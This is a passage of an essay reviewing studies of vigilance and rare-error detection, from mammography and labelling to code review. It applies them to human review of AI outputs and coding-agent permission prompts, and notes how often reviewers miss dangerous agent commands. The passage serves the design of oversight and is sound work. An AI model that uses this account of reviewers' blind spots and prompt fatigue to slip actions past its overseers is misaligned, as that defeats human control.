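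The researchers compared planted targets with a second reader, keeping the amount of work the same. Under double screening, two volunteers searched each image and a third person settled disagreements. Under the alternative, one volunteer searched each image and used the time saved to search catch trials, which were extra images that always contained a target. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Both systems required two people to support a report. The researchers told the volunteers about the catch trials and their purpose, since a hospital could hardly hide them from its radiologists.

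When the target was a faint T, the results favoured catch trials, but not by enough to show that d′ had improved. In a second experiment, fuzzy discs stood for tumours and sharp-edged discs for harmless lumps. Volunteers probably found more of the fuzzy discs with catch trials, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and there was no sign of a higher d′. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a trial in clinics. Only seven pairs took part, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement in d′, but the rise in false alarms was too large to be due to chance.

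Reviewing AI output is probably more like searching for fuzzy discs than searching for letters. The experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos had a d′ of only about 1.1 and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If planted errors made them more willing to object, they would reject many more correct ratings. A team that tries planted flaws should therefore count objections to flawless outputs before and after it starts planting them.

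### Warnings, pledges and rewards

A cheaper idea is to tell reviewers that they miss too much. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a test in which 60 people with no medical training searched 500 mammograms for cancers they had learned to recognise. Only 20 of the mammograms contained one. After each block, the researchers gave two of the three groups false figures. They told one group that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%, and told another that they were missing about 16.5%. The third group received no feedback.

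The people who heard bad news missed fewer cancers than the others, took longer before they answered "absent", and raised more false alarms. Their d′ did not change significantly, so they had mostly become more willing to report cancer. Good news made no difference. In a second experiment, the researchers told people that both their misses and their false alarms were too high, to try to reduce both. Misses did not fall significantly, and false alarms went up.

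An employer who gives reviewers false feedback will probably be found out. In these experiments, the people who heard bad news also reported less motivation than the others. Planted flaws would let a team tell reviewers their true miss rates instead. The experiments don't show whether that works, but a reviewer who learns that they miss 40% of planted flaws might react much like someone who falsely believes it, and a reviewer with a good score might not react at all.

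The same researchers tried appeals to conscience. Twenty people who signed a pledge to search as well as they could for a T among Ls missed fewer Ts than 20 who signed nothing, without a significant rise in false alarms. With mammograms, a pledge made no difference. But people who first read a passage about the harm of missed and mistaken diagnoses missed fewer cancers than people who read a neutral one, again with no significant rise in false alarms. The groups were small, and such a passage may help radiologists less because they already know that missed cancers kill people. Reviewers of AI output may learn more from one, since someone who approves agent commands all day may never have seen what a bad command does.

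Rewards have had mixed results. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) had people search for three everyday objects, such as a kettle or a helmet. Half the displays contained one of the three. The most common object accounted for 70% of these appearances and the rarest for 10%. One group of 36 people earned two points for any correct answer within a second. Another 36 earned seven points for finding the rarest object and one for the most common. The points were tickets in a lottery for £25.

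The odds of missing the rarest object were about seven times the odds of missing the most common one when rewards were equal, and about four times when they were unequal. If reward alone had guided people's searches, the difference should have disappeared, because the rarest object was worth seven times as much and appeared a seventh as often. Hadjipanayi and colleagues compared the two groups only after seeing the results. They also analysed accuracy only for displays that contained a target, so it is unclear whether unequal rewards led to more false alarms.

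They also describe earlier work by Navalpakkam and colleagues that eliminated the effect. People in that work searched for a single target and lost more points for missing it than for a false alarm. Other researchers have failed to offset rarity with rewards. Money seems able to shift people's priorities, but a small prize for speed may not outweigh what they learn from hundreds of displays.

### A field experiment with labellers

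The best evidence from real work comes from DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. In the main experiment of *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, 290 users had to identify blasts, which are cancerous, in images of white blood cells. A third of the images had known answers. Users received feedback on these images, and their scores on them determined who won prizes. The platform supposedly needed labels for the other two thirds, and users got no feedback on those.

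Blasts always made up 20% of the images without feedback. Among the images with feedback, they made up 20% for half of the groups and 50% for the other half. At each level, some users answered yes or no, while others used a slider to say how likely it was that the cell was a blast. Using 50% blasts in the feedback images raised their overall share only from 20% to 30%, but users were told the right answers only for the feedback images, half of which were blasts.

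When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, individual users missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the other images and raised false alarms on roughly 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. With balanced feedback, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates came closer together. As with bursts and probes, the feedback images changed how people judged images without feedback. This is good evidence that the method works outside the laboratory, at least for people who compete for a prize.

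Asking for probabilities helped in a different way, by preserving users' doubt. The researchers combined nine answers to each image into one label. When feedback contained few blasts, combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts, and averaged probabilities missed far fewer. A user who thinks a cell has a 45% chance of being a blast has to answer "no" to a yes-or-no question but can enter 45% on a slider.

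The averages were still too low, however. After the researchers had adjusted each user's answers, about three quarters of the cells with an average between 29% and 43% were in fact blasts. Since the platform knew the right answers for a third of the images, it could measure this error and correct it. The researchers did so with the formula

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here p is the probability people gave that a cell is a blast, and f is the corrected probability. Both sides of the equation are in log odds, the logarithm of the chance that the cell is a blast divided by the chance that it isn't. Raising β moves every answer towards "blast", and raising α pushes answers away from 50%. A computer chooses the α and β that best fit the images with known answers, then applies them to the rest. If α is 1 and β is 1.1, the odds triple and an answer of 30% becomes 56%, which changes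 the label from "healthy" to "blast" without anyone looking at the cell again.

The researchers applied this correction twice, first to each user's answers and then to the averages. When feedback contained few blasts, the first step raised individual users' miss rate to nearly 60%, probably partly because each user had seen too few images with known answers for a reliable correction. The second step more than made up for this, and the final labels missed about 9% of the blasts, with false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells. The researchers did not try the second step on its own, so it isn't clear that the first is needed.

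They then trained image-recognition models on the different sets of labels and tested them on new images. The models partly reproduced the labellers' biases. Those trained on yes-or-no labels from users whose feedback included few blasts missed 24% of the blasts, slightly less than the labels themselves. Among the models from that feedback condition, those trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest. But the models' probabilities were less accurate than those in their training labels, so models still need checking even when their labels have been corrected.

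For labellers of AI output, this is probably the most practical remedy so far, since many labelling teams already mix in items with known answers. But a prevalence of 20% is not rare, and nobody knows whether the correction would work as well at 0.5%, where a team would need a great many known items to include even a few flawed ones. The correction also works only if people have some suspicion of the items they pass, and the programmers who missed silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were mostly confident in the code.

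### Whether checking pays

Reviewers may also skip careful checks because the checks aren't worth their time. *Counting the Bandages*, whose experiment tested an AI reviewer and not people, gives an example in which a check takes 27 minutes and an undetected error wastes 10 hours. If checks find every error, checking saves time only when more than 4.5% of outputs contain one, since 27 minutes is 4.5% of 10 hours. If checks find 80% of errors, the error rate must exceed about 5.6%.

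The reviewer's own break-even rate can be far higher, because the reviewer spends all 27 minutes but may bear little of the later loss. Someone who would lose only one of the 10 hours breaks even at an error rate of 45%. With a good AI system, this person saves time by approving everything, even if the instructions ask for careful review.

An employer could try to fix this by paying reviewers for correct results, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that this gets more expensive as AI improves. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of their work from Wharton, the business school where both teach, calls this the human-AI contracting paradox. When errors are rare, reviewers spend nearly all their effort on outputs that were already right, so the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply. A company might then rationally let the AI work unchecked, or even prefer a less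 reliable system that keeps people engaged.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. Suppose an AI system is wrong with probability p, and a careful check finds and corrects a share q of its errors. The check raises the probability of a correct result from 1 − p to 1 − p + pq, so it adds only pq to the reviewer's chance of earning a bonus for a correct result. If checking takes effort worth k to the reviewer, the bonus must be at least k/(pq) to make checking worthwhile, and this minimum grows without limit as p approaches zero.

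Paying only for a random sample of results does not help, because the bonus has to rise to make up for the unsampled results. Yin and colleagues prove that cleverer schemes, such as a large prize for a perfect record, may slow this rise but can't stop it as long as pay depends only on how many results are correct.

Their solution is to plant errors and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. If a share s of the outputs contains a planted error, the bonus has to be at least k / (sq), whatever the AI system's own error rate. The table shows both schemes for a check that takes a dollar's worth of effort and catches 80% of errors, with planted errors in 5% of outputs.

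| AI error rate | Bonus needed for each correct result | Average bonus paid per output | Bonus needed for each planted error caught | Average bonus paid per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | about $12 | $25 | $1 |
| 1% | $125 | about $125 | $25 | $1 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | about $1,250 | $25 | $1 |

Paying for correct results is expensive because the employer pays the bonus on nearly every output, including all those that were right from the start. With planted errors, the employer pays the bonus only to people who caught something.

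The model behind this solution leaves out false alarms, since effort in it can only correct errors. In practice, a reviewer who earns $25 for each planted error could object to every output and collect every bonus. To prevent this, the employer would also have to deduct pay for objections to sound outputs, which requires some outputs that are known to be sound. The solution also fails if reviewers can tell which errors are planted, since they would then check nothing else.

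The model also assumes that people work only for money. Wharton's summary seems to go too far in claiming that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Evans and colleagues' radiologists still caught 70% of the added cancers in the clinic, and it is unlikely that they did it for a bonus. But there is some evidence that people adjust their effort to the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction.

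Planted flaws and bonuses can make reviewers more careful, but they can't make careful review worth its cost to the employer. If 0.5% of outputs have real flaws and each check takes 27 minutes, reviewers spend 90 hours for each flaw present, to prevent a loss of 10 hours. Checking fewer outputs makes more sense unless a missed flaw does far more damage than that. The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and give people the uncertain ones. Wharton's summary similarly favours AI systems that are predictably weak at some tasks over systems that are equally reliable at everything, because people then know where to look.

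## Second reviewers, smaller tasks and limits on volume

Besides using planted flaws and bonuses to make a reviewer more careful, an organisation can have a second person check the same output or give each reviewer less to check. Most of the evidence on second reviewers comes from breast screening, because many European programmes have two people read every mammogram.

In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms separately, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports that, of 46 screening centres, 13 asked a single third reader to decide and 33 left the decision to a group. The Dutch programme has no arbitration and recalls a woman if either reader asks for it.

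Radiology Business gives figures for more than 805,000 women in England. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of them, and the two readers together flagged 6.19%. After arbitration, 4.08% were recalled. More than 8% of the cancers were spotted only by the second reader, so the programme seems to have found more cancers with fewer recalls than first readers would have alone. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of arbitration, because women whom the arbitrators dismissed had no further tests, and any cancers among them were found only later.

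Second readers do not always form their own opinion. In many English breast screening centres, they can see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed data on 1.1 million women. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if the software hid that decision and in 33.0% if the software showed it. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made almost no difference.

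Nobody assigned the centres at random, and first readers also recalled fewer women where the software hid their decisions from second readers, so other differences between centres may explain part of this. The rate of detected cancers was about the same either way. But Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study of screening without arbitration, which caught 83% of cancers when second readers could not see the first decision and 76% when they could. A programmer giving a second opinion on a pull request can usually see a colleague's earlier approval. Hiding it would take little effort, though it may not help reviewers catch many more bugs.

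### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both will miss 9% of flaws (0.3 × 0.3). Independence means that a flaw the first reviewer missed is no harder for the second to catch than any other flaw, which is seldom true.

Now suppose that 20% of flaws are invisible to both reviewers, perhaps because neither knows the part of the system where the bug is. Each reviewer still misses 30% in total, so each misses 10 points' worth of the visible flaws, or one in eight. If those misses are independent, both reviewers miss one in 64 of the visible flaws, which is 1.25% of all flaws. Together they miss about 21%. With m for each reviewer's miss rate and u for the share of invisible flaws, the joint miss rate is

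u + (m − u)² / (1 − u)

A third reviewer of the same kind would lower it only to about 20%.

Two readers' misses are also correlated in real screening. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed up 99,013 Dutch screening exams for two years and traced 866 cancers, including those that appeared between screenings. The first reader had found 616 of them and missed 29%. The second reader found another 82, so both had missed 19%. If the second reader had been as good as the first and their misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 8%.

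This overstates the correlation, because some cancers that appeared between screenings had not been visible on the mammogram. If we count only the 704 cancers found at screening, the first reader missed 12.5% and both readers missed less than 1%. But that understates the correlation, because a cancer that both readers missed was counted only if the person who took the mammogram had noticed it. The true correlation must lie between these two estimates.

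The second reader also caused the recall of 530 more healthy women, or between six and seven for each additional cancer. The first reader recalled fewer than four for each cancer found. The additional invasive cancers were more often low grade, and some of these might never have harmed the patient. Coolen and colleagues also say they can't be sure radiologists would read the same way without a colleague as a safety net. If having a second reader makes the first less careful, comparing the results of both readers with those of the first alone overstates the benefit.

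Reviewers of AI-written code probably share blind spots too. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study of silent defects, nine of 12 people fixed the program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed the program that merged class times. The average failure rate across the two tasks was 58%. If a second person had the same chance of success on each program, both people would fail about 45% of the time, rather than the 34% given by squaring the average. The second person would help a lot with the refunds but hardly at all with the class times. A reviewer who has different knowledge or runs different tests might help more than another similar reviewer.

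### Majority votes and single alarms

When several reviewers check the same output, someone has to decide how many objections it takes to stop it. The table assumes that each reviewer misses 30% of flaws and objects to 10% of sound outputs, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Flaws missed | Sound outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, either can stop it | 9% | 19% |
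| Three reviewers, any one can stop it | 2.7% | 27% |
| Three reviewers, the majority decides | 22% | 2.8% |

Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs contain a flaw. One reviewer catches seven of them and also stops 99 sound outputs. If any one of three reviewers can stop an output, they catch nearly all ten but also stop 268 sound ones. A majority vote among the three catches about eight and stops 28 sound ones. It does better than a single reviewer on both counts, which is why teams that label data often rely on votes.

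Voting increases misses when most reviewers miss the flaw. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reports on experiments in which students judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. The students knew how common cancerous cells were in each block of images and got no feedback during the main task. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them. The researchers then randomly selected three, five or seven students' answers to each image and counted the majority as the group's answer. Groups missed more of the cancerous cells than individuals did, and larger groups missed more than smaller ones. When 25% or 50% of the cells were cancerous, groups missed fewer cancerous cells than individuals did and mislabeled fewer healthy cells as cancerous.

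A short calculation shows why. Let p be the chance that one person spots the flaw. At least two of three people spot it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is larger than p when p is above one half and smaller when p is below it. At the students' average of 48.9%, a majority of three people would be right 48.4% of the time, and a majority of seven 47.6%. If all cells were equally hard, the organisation would be paying seven people for a slightly less accurate result than one person would give.

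The loss from requiring a majority is much greater when reviewers miss most dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of them. If three such testers judged each command independently, a majority would refuse only about 5%, while at least one would refuse about 35%. For commands that can destroy data, it makes more sense to let any one reviewer stop the action, provided someone can sort out the false alarms quickly.

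English arbitration resembles an alarm rule in that one objection is enough to send a case to a third reader. But if the third reader judged the case like anyone else, the result would be the same as a majority vote of three. Arbitration may work better than a vote because the third reader knows a colleague saw something and can look for it. A team that reviews AI output could copy this by having the objector point to the suspect line and explain the worry, which a count of votes doesn't record.

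### Reading in opposite orders

If reviewers get worse during a session, two people reviewing the same list in the same order will both be at their worst on the same items. Taylor-Phillips and Wallis's team tested a remedy in the trial at the 46 English centres, which covered 1,194,147 women. For a random half of the batches, the software showed the second reader the cases in the reverse of the first reader's order. For the rest, both readers worked in the same order, sometimes forwards and sometimes backwards, so that they couldn't tell which group a batch was in.

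The change made no significant difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). They disagreed about 3.43% of women with opposite orders and 3.48% with the same order. The result was much the same for the first and last five cases in a batch, where opposite orders should have helped most, and at centres where second readers could not see the first decision.

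One explanation is that readers tired too little for the order to matter, since individual readers' detection of cancers did not fall significantly during a session. A typical batch had only 35 cases, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimate that reading 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes. Readers did recall fewer women as they went on. This could have left disagreements unaffected because the extra women one reader recalled early in a batch may not have been those the other reader would have found suspicious.

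Opposite orders would not help much even if readers did tire. Suppose that each reader misses a share a of flaws in the first half of the list and b in the second half, that misses are otherwise independent, and that one report is enough. With the same order, both readers miss a² of the flaws in the first half and b² in the second. With opposite orders, one reader is always fresh and the other tired, so they both miss ab throughout. The gain is

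(a² + b²)/2 − ab = (a − b)²/2

If the miss rate doubles from 20% to 40%, having two reviewers check the items in opposite orders lowers the share of flaws that both miss from 10% to 8%. If the miss rate rises from 20% to 25%, that share falls by about an eighth of a percentage point.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or about 6% more cancers. Cutting joint misses from 10% to 8% would raise detection by only about 2%, so the trial could easily have missed the effect of a serious decline. Its main result is therefore weak evidence about whether readers tire, and the comparison of early and late cases is better evidence. But the trial gives good reason to doubt that reversing the order is worth much trouble, and some readers complained that they had to reverse the paperwork too.

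### Splitting changes and ordering files

Code reviewers can also tire or lose track within a single item, since one change may cover dozens of files. Programmers often recommend splitting such changes. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018) tested this with 28 software developers and students, who reviewed two changes to a simple arcade game. One change added behaviour for an enemy and the other reorganised existing code. Half the participants saw both changes in one pull request, and half saw them in two separate ones.

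The changes contained three planted bugs, so each group of 14 reviewers could have found 42 in total. The group that reviewed the changes in one combined pull request found 20, and the group that reviewed them in two found 17, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups took around 14 minutes. But the combined group reported six problems that did not exist, compared with one in the other group, and Di Biase and colleagues recommend splitting changes for this reason. The difference in false reports was statistically significant, but it was one of several outcomes they tested and is based on seven comments.

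This experiment provides little evidence about large changes. The whole task was about 100 lines in seven files, which people can read in one sitting even unsplit. Both groups also had the same total amount of code. If splitting helps mainly because reviewers can take a break between parts and start the next with fresh attention, this design would not show that benefit.

There is better evidence that the position of a file matters. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) had 106 participants, most of them developers, review a change of five short files of similar length. The first file contained one bug and the last contained another, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants. The participants did not know in advance that there were bugs.

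| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that leaves out one customer level | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing "break", so the program also runs the next case | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. But of the 50 people who found exactly one of the two bugs, 34 found the one in the first file, an unlikely split if position made no difference. Over both bugs, people found 57% of those in the first file and 40% of those in the last. They also had the first file on screen for longer, 8.6 minutes on average against 6.1. About three quarters of participants nevertheless said the position had not affected whether they found a bug.

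This is a sizeable effect for a change of only five files. Reviewers may simply decide they have done enough before reading the last file closely, so it probably isn't a vigilance decrement in the usual sense. Whatever the cause, an author or a tool could easily put the riskiest file first, instead of keeping the alphabetical order that review tools normally use. In *Code review effectiveness*, Bacchelli describes another experiment in which developers who saw the test code first were much more likely to find a bug in it, and just as likely as others to find the bugs in the main program.

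By contrast, having two reviewers start from opposite ends would help little. With miss rates of 43% in the first file and 60% in the last, the formula gives a gain of about 1.4 percentage points over having both start from the same end. Adding the second reviewer at all would roughly halve the misses, if the two reviewers' misses were independent.

It is harder to tell how much file order matters in large projects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests and found that 56.7% of files in first position later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of files in 30th position. A file counted as needing a fix if the next pull request to change it did so in a commit whose description contained a word such as "fix" or "error". This test is loose, and more than half of all files met it. Only very large pull requests have a 30th file, and files late in the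 alphabet may differ from early ones, so the small difference may have causes other than less careful review.

In the same data, reviewers paid less attention to each file as pull requests grew. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. But files in pull requests of two or three files needed fixes more than 60% of the time, compared with 35% in those with ten files. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. Splitting a change could therefore cause reviewers to miss a bug that is visible only when two of the parts are read together.

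### When more review catches less

If a team adds second reviews without adding reviewers, each reviewer has more work. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of flaws, including 20% that no reviewer can see, and now has to check twice as many outputs so that every output gets two reviews. If the extra work raises each reviewer's miss rate to 45%, two reviewers together miss about 28%. The team does twice as many reviews and catches about 72% of flaws instead of 70%.

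Asking for more review can lower the number of flaws caught. In an invented example, a company chooses how often its coding agent must ask for permission. Under a narrow rule, the agent asks 20 times a day, and these prompts cover 80% of its dangerous actions. Users read the prompts fairly carefully and refuse 60% of the dangerous ones, so they block 48% of all dangerous actions. Under a broad rule, the agent asks 200 times a day and the prompts cover every dangerous action, but users refuse only 30% of them.

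| Rule | Dangerous actions covered | Hit rate on those | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts a day | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| 200 prompts a day | 100% | 30% | 30% |

In this example, the broad rule stops far fewer dangerous actions than the narrow rule, even though it requires a prompt before every one. It would need a hit rate above 48% to stop more. In general, wider coverage stops more dangerous actions only if the hit rate falls by a smaller factor than coverage rises.

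The hit rate should probably fall somewhat under the broad rule. If the agent attempts one dangerous action a day, 4% of the prompts are dangerous under the narrow rule but only 0.5% under the broad one, so the low-prevalence effect should be stronger. Users would also have less time for each prompt. Reading 20 prompts for a minute each takes 20 minutes, while reading 200 for ten seconds each takes more than half an hour. Some users would switch the prompts off. But nobody seems to have measured how the hit rate changes when the same people get ten times as many prompts, so a fall from 60% to 30% is a guess.

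A company could compare the two rules itself. It already has logs of how many prompts people get. To measure the hit rate, it could randomly assign users to the two rules and plant one harmless imitation of a dangerous command among each user's prompts. About 40 users per rule would be enough to detect a difference between hit rates of 60% and 30%, but distinguishing 60% from the break-even rate of 48% would take about 270 per rule.

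Coverage is harder to measure, because it depends on dangerous actions that never triggered a prompt. Someone would have to inspect a random sample of the actions that ran without a prompt. If all the actions in a sample of 3,000 are harmless, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 unprompted actions is dangerous. For an agent that takes thousands of actions a day, that could still mean several dangerous actions daily, so it makes sense to sample more heavily from actions that delete data, change live systems or send information outside the company.

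The company would also need to know how much harm the uncovered actions could do. If the uncovered 20% are mostly deletions of temporary files, the narrow rule is clearly better. If they include wiping the customer database, the company should add a prompt for that one action, which would hardly change the daily total.
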